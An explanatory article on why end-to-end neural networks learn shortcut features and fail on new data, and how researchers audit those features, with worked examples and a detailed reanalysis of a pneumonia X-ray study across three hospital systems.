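# Features that neural networks learn for themselves: why they fail on new data and whether they can be audited, with cases from medicine

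## How a network forms its own intermediate representations, and what it means to audit them

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers train the network by supplying many examples with the right answers attached, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's answers match. In medicine, an example is often an image, such as a chest X-ray, and the answer is a diagnosis. Many of these networks score well on images that their developers kept back for testing, but some then do much worse at another hospital.

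One common cause of failure on new data is the features that a network forms in its middle layers. Most of these systems use end-to-end learning, in which engineers train all stages of the model together, from raw input to final label, without specifying the steps in between. The network learns during training which signs of disease to use, and these can differ from the ones a doctor would expect. To audit a model, researchers examine which features it relies on rather than measure its accuracy.

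### From pixels to features

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel. The first layer of an image network takes small patches of that grid, multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero. If the weights are −1 on the left of the patch and +1 on the right, the total is large wherever the picture goes from dark to bright from left to right, so the layer's output marks vertical edges. Each later layer does the same kind of arithmetic on the outputs of the layer before it, so the second layer can respond to corners or curves.

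The numbers a network computes between input and output are its intermediate representation, and later layers use them in place of the raw data. A feature is a property of the input that a representation captures, whether or not people have a name for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, recounts how Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus inspected an early image classifier in 2014. They found that its first layers detected edges and its deeper layers detected increasingly complex patterns, though no programmer had specified either.

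During training, a formula called the loss measures how far the network's prediction is from the label and gives the result as a single number, which is higher for worse predictions. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. It works from the last layer to the first, using the results from each layer to calculate those for the layer before it. Each weight is then adjusted slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

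A network with one weight per layer shows how training changes an intermediate value using only the error at the output, where the label applies. Suppose the input is 2 and the first weight is 0.5, so the intermediate value is 1. The second weight is 3, so the output is 3, and the label is 5. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope of the loss at the output is 3 − 5 = −2. The slope for the second weight is −2 × 1 = −2. For the intermediate value it is −2 × 3 = −6, and for the first weight −6 × 2 = −12. Subtracting 0.01 times each weight's slope from that weight changes the second weight to 3.02 and the first to 0.62. The intermediate value then rises from 1 to 1.24 and the output from 3 to about 3.74.

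Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that if two features reduce the loss equally well, the training objective does not favor either one.

In a pipeline with features designed by people, one routine might outline the lungs on an X-ray and a second measure how much of the lung area is opaque, since pneumonia usually shows up as a white haze. A final rule then reports pneumonia when the opaque share passes some threshold. Because people defined what that share means in advance, a radiologist can check it against the image, and an engineer can see which stage went wrong when the system fails. But the pipeline ignores every useful sign its designers left out. A network trained end to end isn't limited to the signs people chose, but its intermediate values have no predefined meaning to check. As Geirhos, Jacobsen and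 colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, nothing requires the intermediate computations of standard deep networks to be interpretable by people. For some special cases, theorems show that the final label is enough to teach a network the right intermediate step.

### Two features that predict the label equally well

Suppose a network has reduced each X-ray to two numbers. The first is +1 if the lung is opaque and −1 if it is clear. The second is +1 if the X-ray shows the small metal marker that technicians on one ward use, and −1 if it does not. The last layer multiplies the first number by a weight *a* and the second by a weight *b*, adds the products to get a score *s*, and outputs 1/(1 + e^−s) as the probability of pneumonia. The loss for each patient is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer.

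Now let the training data come from a hospital that sends all its pneumonia patients, and nobody else, to that ward. Every sick patient has +1 for both numbers and every healthy patient −1 for both. The score is then (*a* + *b*) or −(*a* + *b*), and the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Three networks with a sum of 4 are indistinguishable in training and disagree completely about patients who break the pattern:

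| Weights (opacity, marker) | Training loss per patient | Reported risk: opaque lung, no marker | Reported risk: clear lung, marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 0.018 | 98% | 2% |
| 2, 2 | 0.018 | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 4 | 0.018 | 2% | 98% |

More patients from the same hospital would not help, because each of them would add the same amount to all three losses.

These networks have the same loss, but the training procedure can still lead to one rather than another. If both weights start at zero, each update adds the same amount to both, and training arrives at (2, 2). But if the marker is bright and high-contrast, it might register as ±3 where opacity registers as ±1. The slope of the loss is then three times as steep for the marker's weight, so that weight grows three times as fast. Because it also multiplies a number three times as large, the marker supplies nine-tenths of the score. When the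 score for a sick training patient reaches 4, opacity contributes 0.4 and the marker 3.6. A pneumonia patient without the marker then gets a score of 0.4 − 3.6 = −3.2, which corresponds to a reported risk of 4%.

The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the evidence the task is meant to use. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They demonstrated this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. A simple three-layer network learned position, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the researchers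 moved the shapes around. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same weights at every position in the image. Which rule a network learns thus depends partly on its architecture. It also depends on how the network is trained, since the usual optimisers favour simple functions and the standard classification loss tends to make a network stop learning once it has found one simple predictor.

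In hospitals, shortcuts often come from a confounder, a factor such as the hospital or scanner that is linked to both the image and the label. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, list scanner artefacts, acquisition protocols, hospital workflows and imbalances in the patient population. The ward in the example is a confounder because it leaves a marker on the film and has all the pneumonia cases.

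The broader problem is underspecification, in which many models fit the training objective equally well but behave differently on new data. It can occur without one obvious shortcut, because a real network has millions of weights and thousands of partly redundant features and can reach the same loss in many ways.

### What a test score can and cannot separate

Developers usually hold back a random part of their data and test the network on it. This is an internal test, because the data come from the same sites as the training data. An external test uses data from other sites. All three networks in the table would score perfectly on an internal test, and their scores would differ on an external test only if the new hospital used its markers differently.

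The score in most clinical studies is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three sick patients get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy ones get 0.5 and 0.2, the sick patient ranks higher in five of the six sick-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

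An AUC depends on which patients are compared. Suppose two hospitals have 100 patients each, 80 with pneumonia at the first and 20 at the second, and a network recognises only which hospital a patient comes from. Its AUC is 0.5 within either hospital but 0.80 over the pooled patients, because a random sick patient probably comes from the first hospital and a random healthy one from the second. An internal test on new patients from the same two hospitals would give 0.80 again.

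*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; first circulated in 2020) showed that medical models trained in nearly the same way can behave differently on new data. The researchers trained the same model several times, changing little except the random seed (the arbitrary number that fixes the starting weights), and compared the copies on stress tests, which are test sets that differ from the training data in one chosen respect. Ten copies of a network that graded diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs did about equally well on the standard test, but their performance varied more on pictures from a camera type missing from the training data. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied more on particular skin types than they did overall. For acute kidney injury, the researchers trained fifteen networks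 on health records, and their predictions diverged when the researchers changed the timing of the records and the set of laboratory tests in them. A genomics experiment gave similar results.

The groups of models were small, and the spread in scores doesn't show which features the copies differ in. Still, the result shows that two models can have the same score on held-out data without being interchangeable, contrary to a common assumption.

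Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured what this means for individual patients in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 1,500 networks on CT scans, X-rays, ultrasound, eye scans and blood-cell images. In the main experiment, they made 50 copies for each pairing of dataset and architecture, identical except for the random starting weights of the last layer. Statistical tests distinguished only two of these 1,000 networks from the best copy in their group. Yet the share of cases in which at least one of the 50 copies gave a different diagnosis ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Small test sets partly explain why the tests found so few differences, since accuracy on breast ultrasound varied by up to 16% between copies of one architecture. Agreement between copies also doesn't prove that a diagnosis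 is correct, because all the copies made the same mistake on some images.

Comparisons between published models still tend to leave out differences between random seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that if two seeds of one medical imaging model can differ significantly, a significant difference between two separate models is hard to interpret.

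### Encoding a feature and relying on it

Researchers cannot tell the candidates apart by their scores, so they look inside the network. Their simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a given property from a network's internal activations (the numbers in its intermediate representation). Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe succeeds, the representation encodes the property. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that probes recovered patients' age, race and sex from networks trained only to detect disease, across X-rays, eye images and skin photographs.

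The diagnoses may or may not depend on those attributes. A representation encodes a feature if the feature can be read from it, but the model relies on the feature only if changing it changes the output. In the first network in the table, a probe could read the marker perfectly from the two numbers that enter the last layer, but the marker has no effect on any diagnosis because its weight is zero. Barez and colleagues say such information may be "leftover" from earlier processing. They add that a probe can succeed by detecting something correlated with the property, and can miss a property that is present because the probe is too simple. Yanai Elazar and colleagues concluded in 2021 that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with how much the property matters to the task, according to the summary in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026).

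For medical images, the gap between what a representation encodes and what a classifier uses is large. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 230,697 chest X-rays through six foundation models (large models trained on broad data and reused for many tasks). For each of 24 patient characteristics, they measured how well a probe could recover it from the representation. They then subtracted the part of the representation that the characteristic predicted, retrained a simple classifier for findings such as fluid or an enlarged heart, and recorded the fall in AUC. Probes recovered sex with an AUC of 0.942, but subtracting it lowered the classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover, with an AUC of 0.774, but subtracting it caused the largest fall, 0.018.

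The subtraction removed only what a linear formula could capture, and a more flexible probe could still predict sex from what was left. The team tried a stronger removal method on five of the characteristics, and the ranking of those five did not change. The classifiers were also new ones trained on top of frozen models, so the figures show what a simple classifier can do with these representations, not how a diagnostic network trained end to end behaves.

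Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs and gave each network a second output that predicted the patient's age. By strengthening, weakening or reversing the training signal from that output, they could make a network encode age more or less strongly. They then compared networks from which age could be predicted about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so a probe for age would have given nearly the same result on each. Error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life when the training data were balanced for age, but by 47% when the researchers had selected the data so that patients with fluid were about 11 years older than the rest.

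To show that a network relies on a feature, an auditor has to change the feature in the image, or erase it from the representation, and see whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues describe two ways that erasure can mislead. It may damage neighbouring features, which can change the output even if the network doesn't use the erased feature. And if the network holds the same information in a second place, the output may stay the same even though the network uses that information.

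### What an audit can ask

An audit can ask which features a representation contains, which of them the model relies on, and whether the resulting list is complete. The methods in use fall into a few families:

- Heat maps, or saliency maps, mark the parts of an input that most influenced the output.
- Altered images change one thing in the picture and compare the outputs; a counterfactual image is a realistic altered version that makes the model change its answer.
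- Probes and concept tests look in the activations for a property that people have named, and some concept tests also measure how far the output responds to it.
- Sparse autoencoders are second networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, in the hope that people can interpret each one.
- Stress tests measure performance on data chosen to break a suspected link, often as worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the subgroup where the model does worst.
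- Concept bottlenecks change the design, so that the model first predicts human-named concepts and then computes its answer from them.

Probes test only whether a feature is present in the network. Altered images and stress tests examine whether the network relies on it, but someone must think of a marker before anyone can cover it up or collect films without it. Heat maps and sparse autoencoders don't require anyone to suspect a particular feature in advance, which is much of their appeal, but a person still has to work out what the highlighted patch or unnamed feature is.

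Completeness is the hardest of the three to establish. Showing that a network uses the intended feature does not rule out that it also uses others. For a sick patient from the training hospital, the network in the table with weights (2, 2) gives a risk of 98%. Changing only the lung, from opaque to clear, lowers the risk to 50%. An auditor would rightly conclude that the network relies on opacity. But it relies equally on the marker, and an auditor who tested only opacity would have no reason to suspect this.

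## When a final label is enough to teach the right intermediate step

A network that learns only from final labels can fail in two ways. It may find no useful intermediate step and never learn the task, or it may learn a step that fits the labels but isn't the one its designers intended, such as detecting the ward marker instead of an opaque lung. Developers can hardly miss the first failure, because accuracy stays near chance, but they can miss the second, because the network may still get a perfect test score. Researchers have studied both failures on toy problems, where they know the right intermediate step and can check whether the network found it.

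### Modules that learn alone but not together

*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) describes an experiment with chains of small identical modules. Each module receives one of ten numbers, passes it through a bottleneck of four units and has to output the same number. A module has only 94 weights and learns the task easily when trained alone. Glasmachers then trained whole chains with a label only for the final output. Training time grew roughly tenfold with each added module. With five modules, eight of ten runs had still not succeeded after a billion gradient calculations.

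He also put these modules on top of a network that reads handwritten digits and is about 99.3% accurate on its own. With two added modules, three of ten runs learned to recognise all the digits; with three modules, one run did, and with four, none did. In the failed networks, even the first layer of the digit reader stayed close to its random starting weights. This happens because backpropagation calculates the slope for each weight using the weights in all the later modules, and while those are still random, the slope gives little useful direction.

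In a third experiment, a simulated robot had to plan five moves on a small board. One module learned how the board worked and another chose the moves. When Glasmachers trained them together, only 47 of 100 runs succeeded. In the rest, the robot learned to turn on the spot, which avoided penalties. When the modules were trained separately, the first learned how the board worked from random moves, and the second learned to plan once it had a finished model of the board.

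Glasmachers calls his problems "necessarily somewhat contrived" and leaves open whether networks for real tasks face the same limits. His modules used an older type of unit whose slope is never more than a quarter, so the error signal tends to shrink at every module. Most current image networks use other units and add connections that skip layers, so the difficulty is probably smaller for them than his numbers indicate.

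### Parity, with and without the intermediate answers

A cleaner example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A running XOR can compute it. The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same, so each new 1 flips the running answer and each new 0 leaves it unchanged.

| Three bits | XOR of the first two | XOR of that with the third (the answer) |
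|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 |

No single bit predicts the answer. Of the four strings that start with 0, two have the answer 1 and two have the answer 0. The same is true of the four that start with 1, and of the other two positions. Knowing two bits doesn't help either without the third. But each running XOR is easy to learn from the one before, because it depends only on that value and the next bit, which have just four combinations.

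The task becomes much harder if only half of the string's *d* bits matter and the network has to discover which. With 32 bits, there are about 600 million possible sets of 16. A network that has found 15 of the right 16 still matches the labels only half the time, because the missing bit flips the answer in half of all cases. A nearly right guess therefore scores no better than a wrong one, so training has no gradient to follow.

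In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) added labels for the parity of each pair of relevant bits, then of each group of four, and so on up to the full set. With 32 bits, there are 496 possibilities for a relevant pair, compared with 600 million for the full set. They proved that with these labels a simple recurrent network (one that reads its input an item at a time) can reach any error rate above zero, and that the number of updates it needs grows only as a fixed power of *d*. Without the labels, the error rate stays close to one half unless the number of updates grows exponentially with *d*.

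The proof assumes that the bits are random and that the network receives the true earlier answers during training. The negative half also applies only to full gradient descent, which calculates each slope from all the data at once. Other researchers have shown that a network trained with the stochastic version, which engineers normally use, can learn parity from a specially constructed starting point. Wies and colleagues extended the positive half to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, but for those functions the negative half rests on unproven assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory. They also tested a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. On 32 bits, it learned the task easily with the intermediate labels but had learned nothing after more than two million steps without them. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns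 Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) proves that a similar gap exists beyond parity, for a small attention model that has to learn whether all, or any, of a hidden set of bits are 1.

The final labels contain enough information to identify the right set, but the search for it fails. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 40 examples would almost certainly leave only the right one. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) proves a more general result about step-by-step computations whose rule comes from a family of limited complexity. The number of examples a learner needs grows at most in proportion to the number of steps if it sees only final answers, and doesn't grow at all if it sees the steps. The result doesn't cover how long it takes to find a rule that fits the examples.

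*Learning through Internalization* (2026) and *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) both prove that a simplified transformer can learn parity if training starts with the intermediate answers and then removes them in stages. At the end, the network gives the final answer directly. This shows that the network was able to represent the solution from the start, even though training on final labels alone would not have found it.

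Wies and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear which real tasks are like parity. Diagnosis from images probably isn't, at least in the cases that get published, because a network with a high AUC has evidently learned something that predicts the label.

### Training one part at a time

Glasmachers suggested training simple modules first and separately. He could do that because he knew what each module should output. Nobody has such targets for the layers of a diagnostic network, so engineers usually substitute greedy training, in which they train each part to do as well as it can without any signal from the later parts.

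*Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of training a 32-layer network to classify small photographs: training it end to end, and splitting it into parts that were each trained to predict the label. The error rate was 7.37% with end-to-end training, but 10.30% with two parts, 16.07% with four and 24.59% with sixteen. The early parts separated the classes better than the same layers in the end-to-end network, but they discarded information that later layers needed. Changing the objective to encourage preservation of each part's input largely repaired the damage. *Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) offers a related explanation, that joint training lets the upper layers keep correcting the features below them, while layer-by-layer training freezes those features too early.

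The same problem appears in language models. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 400 million parameters in this way. End-to-end training gave a prediction loss of 2.418. The loss was 0.041 higher when they divided the model into two blocks and 0.112 higher with four. Their best design reduced the four-block gap to 0.062. Later blocks barely improved on the first block's output. Each figure comes from a single run.

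Greedy training doesn't always do worse than end-to-end training, though. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, compared the two methods on image networks that learn without labels. End-to-end training was clearly better in narrow networks. In their widest four-layer network, greedy training was better in all three runs, and in the run they show in detail, its best accuracy was 78.29% against 77.43%. Part of the difference arose because the end-to-end network got worse late in training. A wide layer may have room to keep information that a narrow one would discard.

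The error signal from the final label usually helps early layers learn something useful to later layers, though not necessarily what the designers intended.

### A different step that fits equally well

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, studied networks that read two handwritten digits and then apply a rule to them, with labels only for the result. If the rule is addition and the same digit reader handles both images, the labels settle everything. Two pictures of a 3 have the label 6, so the reader must output 3 for each, and the same argument works for every other digit. A system with the addition rule built in scored 0.98 on the sums and 0.99 on the digits. (The scores are F1 scores, which count both missed and false answers; 1 is perfect.)

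If the label records only whether the sum is odd or even, the digit reader can read any even digit as any even digit, and any odd digit as any odd digit, and the system will still get the label right. That allows 5^10, or nearly ten million, ways of reading the ten digits. The same system, with the correct rule built in, scored 0.99 on the labels but 0.43 on the digits.

In another experiment the network had to learn the rule too, and the training data never included an even digit followed by an odd one. An odd sum therefore always came from an odd digit followed by an even one, and a network could fit every label by detecting that order. The network scored 0.99 on new pairs of the familiar kinds, so an internal test would have missed the problem, but it scored only 0.01 on the missing kind. When the researchers labelled the digits as well, the score on the missing pairs rose only to 0.40.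 It reached 0.97 when they also trained the rule directly on the true digits.

Bortolotti and colleagues proved a condition under which final labels are enough to teach a model the intended concepts. If no wrong combination of concepts and rule fits all the training data, every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts and the intended rule, apart from reordering and renaming. The proof assumes that the image determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the final stage gains nothing by spreading probability over several concepts. Researchers can count the wrong combinations for a task with two digits, but nobody can list them for chest X-rays.

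Naming the concepts afterwards doesn't solve the problem either. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains that an auditor can match learned concepts to human ones if the network has only shuffled them, for example by always outputting 4 for an 8. But if the network has merged two digits into one concept, renaming can't separate them.

Other theorems are more encouraging. Reizinger, Bizeul and Juhos (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that ordinary classification recovers the true underlying factors up to a linear transformation, if the data arise in a particular way. Each number in the network may then blend several factors, but a linear probe can separate them. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) assumes less about the form of the data but requires the classes to be diverse enough. This fits the digit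 experiments, in which labels with 19 possible sums were enough to teach the network the right digits, while labels with two possible parities were not. A diagnosis of "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" is more like the parity label, since it also has only two possible values.

### Recovering small, rare patterns from final labels

The most detailed positive result concerns motifs, which are patterns that occupy little of the input. *Sparling* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023) trained networks that have two parts. The first part marks where motifs occur, and the second computes the answer from those marks alone. Between them, a threshold sets nearly every value to zero. Training starts with a loose threshold and gradually tightens it, because the network learns nothing if the threshold is strict from the start.

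They proved that if such a network makes few errors on the final labels, it also makes few errors about the motifs, apart from renaming them or shifting them slightly. The theorem has these conditions:

- **Local and sparse:** A small patch is enough to recognise each motif, motifs are rare, and the network marks as many as really exist.
- **Separate:** Motifs never lie close together.
- **Sufficient:** The motifs contain everything needed for the label. Their appearance doesn't depend on where they are or what else is in the image, and the background has the same statistical properties everywhere.
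- **Necessary:** Often enough, deleting a motif or swapping it for another gives an arrangement that could also occur in the data but has a different label.

In the main test, each image contained three to six different digits in a rough circle, with noise added. The label listed the digits counterclockwise from the smallest. The network never received a digit's position or a picture of a single digit, but it still learned to mark the digits. It placed 1.48% of its marks on nothing, missed 0.42% of the digits, and confused one digit with another in 1.16% of cases. Its error on the final sequence was 0.74%.

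The network learned the right intermediate step because of the strict threshold. A network with a weak penalty on activity instead of the threshold had a slightly lower final error, 0.68%, so anyone comparing only final accuracy would have preferred it. But 37% of its intermediate values were active, nearly all of its marks were on empty space, and it confused digits about half the time.

These experiments are better evidence than the theorem. The theorem bounds the motif error by the final error times a constant, and for the digit images the formula in the proof makes that constant at least 70,000. At a final error of 0.74%, the bound is therefore above 100% and guarantees nothing, although the network did much better in practice than the worst case.

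On recordings of spoken digits, the method misidentified 5.4% of single digits from speakers in the training data and 8.0% from new speakers. A network trained directly on labelled digits misidentified 4.3% from the new speakers. On images of mathematical formulas, where the label was the code that produces the formula, the network often missed fraction bars because it could predict the code without them, as the necessity condition implies. The researchers also tested the method on RNA splicing, where the motifs are sites at which proteins bind. These sites can overlap, and the data also violate the sufficiency condition. The network distinguished the kinds of site better than chance, but it missed more sites than a random baseline did.

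### Which conditions hospital data would break

Hospital images are more like the RNA than the digits. The haze of pneumonia can spread over much of a lung, and judging whether a heart is enlarged means comparing its width with the chest's, so neither finding fits in a small patch. Findings overlap, as when fluid covers part of an infected lung. The background isn't uniform, since the ribs, heart and diaphragm appear in roughly the same places in every chest X-ray.

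A confounder breaks the theorem's sufficiency condition, which is that the image and the label are connected only through the motifs. For example, if sicker patients go to one hospital and its scanner makes slightly darker images, the brightness of the whole image also predicts the label.

Necessity fails when two signs always occur together. In the ward example, no patient in the training data has an opaque lung without a marker, so deleting the marker produces an arrangement that never occurs in that data. Requiring sparsity could make this worse. A metal marker is small, has sharp edges and looks the same in every film, so it fits the description of a motif better than pneumonia does. A network allowed to mark only one spot per image could predict every label in that hospital's data by marking the metal.

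## A pneumonia classifier tested at three hospital systems

The ward that marks its X-rays with metal is an invented example, but researchers found something similar in real hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays and tested them at hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. To their knowledge, this was the first such test of a network that reads radiology images.

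The researchers used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

Some of that difference is real. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's were of outpatients. But the labelling rules also differed. At Mount Sinai, the team trained a text classifier on 405 reports they had labelled by hand, and the classifier counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The NIH labels came from other software with stricter rules, and the Indiana labels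 came from people who read the reports. Nobody knows how much of Mount Sinai's 34.2% is due to how reports were worded and labelled rather than to disease.

The network was a DenseNet-121, a standard image network with about seven million weights, which had already learned to classify everyday photographs. The team trained one copy on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They held back a fifth of the patients at each of these hospitals for testing and used Indiana's pneumonia labels only for testing. The AUCs were:

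| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained at one of the two large hospitals did worse at the other. The network trained on data from both scored 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

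This network's score of 0.815 on Indiana's X-rays was the highest any of the three networks got there. The odd score is 0.931, because the pooled test contains exactly the same X-rays as the two separate tests, on which the same network scored only 0.733 and 0.805. Adding a second hospital's data had hardly changed how well it could pick out the pneumonia patients within either hospital.

### What the hospital alone predicts

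The extra points come from comparing patients at different hospitals. In the pooled test, most of the sick-healthy comparisons used to calculate the AUC pair a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH.

The Mount Sinai test set had 8,388 X-rays, and the published accuracy figures imply that about 3,003 of them were positive (35.8%, slightly above the rate for the whole hospital). About 265 of the 22,062 X-rays in the NIH test set were positive. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 3,003 of the 3,268 positive X-rays (91.9%), and the NIH supplied 21,797 of the 27,182 negative ones (80.2%). Multiplying these shares gives the frequency of each kind of positive-negative pair. For example, 73.7% of pairs (0.919 × 0.802) have a positive X-ray from Mount Sinai and a negative one from the NIH.

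| Positive X-ray | Negative X-ray | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly by hospital alone | Ranked correctly by hospital first, then by the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.2% | 50% | 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 6.5% | 50% | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| **AUC** | | | **0.860** | **0.931** |

The fourth column describes a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, regardless of what the lungs look like. Pairs from the same hospital are ties and count as half, so the AUC is 0.737 + 0.5 × (0.182 + 0.065) = 0.860. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their data after outside reviewers had seen the first analysis, and got 0.861.

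The last column uses the same rule but breaks the ties by the network's ranking within each hospital. The result is 0.737 + 0.182 × 0.805 + 0.065 × 0.733 = 0.931, the network's actual score.

The match doesn't prove that the network put every Mount Sinai X-ray first, since successes in the last row could offset a few mistakes in the first. But given its scores within each hospital, it must have ranked about 98% of the mixed pairs correctly. The same calculation gives 79% for the network trained only at the NIH and 89% for the one trained only at Mount Sinai. Neither could have learned that the two hospitals had different pneumonia rates. They probably did well on mixed pairs partly because Mount Sinai's patients had more visible lung disease. Training on both hospitals raised the figure to 98% but barely improved the scores within either hospital.

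The pneumonia rate is 34.2% at Mount Sinai, or odds of about 0.52, and 1.2% at the NIH, or odds of about 0.012, which is 43 times lower. If a patient's lungs look suspicious enough to multiply the odds by four, the probability of pneumonia is 68% at Mount Sinai and about 5% at the NIH. A network that takes the hospital into account therefore gives better probabilities for these two hospitals than one that uses only the lungs, so it has a lower training loss. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) explains shortcuts in general as differences in disease rates between groups of patients, with chest drains as its example.

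This doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai, because all of that doctor's patients are at Mount Sinai. The team set the threshold separately on each test set so that the network caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening tool might. On the pooled test, the network correctly cleared 71% of the X-rays without pneumonia. It cleared 45% within Mount Sinai and only 23% within the NIH and in Indiana. Of the Indiana X-rays it flagged, 1.3% were positive for pneumonia.

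### Changing only the pneumonia rates

The two hospitals differed in many ways besides their pneumonia rates, so Zech and colleagues built five cohorts in which they set the rates themselves. Each cohort had 20,000 cases, half from each hospital, and 5% of the cases were positive. The cohorts differed only in how the positive cases were split between the hospitals. The third column below is calculated from the rates, and the last two are the networks' scores.

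| NIH rate | Mount Sinai rate | AUC from hospital alone | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia rates were equal at the two training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from its own hospitals. When the rates differed, it scored much higher at its own hospitals but no higher in Indiana. The amount of data and the number of positive cases stayed the same throughout, so they can't explain the rise. The sicker patients at Mount Sinai can't explain it either, because the score also rose when the team made the rate higher in the NIH data.

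The apparent decline in Indiana, from 0.732 to 0.641, is much less certain. Indiana had only 39 positive X-rays, and the 95% confidence intervals for those two scores are 0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730. That is too few positive X-rays to tell whether the network trained on both hospitals was better in Indiana than the other two. The small number may also explain why neither single-hospital network did significantly worse in Indiana than on X-rays from the hospital where it was trained.

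### How an X-ray reveals its hospital

A network can use a hospital system's pneumonia rate only if it can recognise the system from the image. To check whether this was possible, the team trained another network to identify the hospital system. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH (over 99.9%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (over 99.9%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

A network trained and used at a single hospital may still learn shortcuts. Another network identified which Mount Sinai department had taken a portable X-ray, without error, for 5,805 images from inpatient wards and 449 from the emergency department. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a classifier could also use the department as a shortcut. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with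 black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

Heat maps of the hospital detector often highlighted a corner of the X-ray, where technicians place a small metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. Hospitals use different tokens, so the token indicates which hospital took the X-ray. But the detector could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. The team divided the network's last image layer into a grid of 49 regions and calculated what each region would predict without the others. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 regions each identified the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

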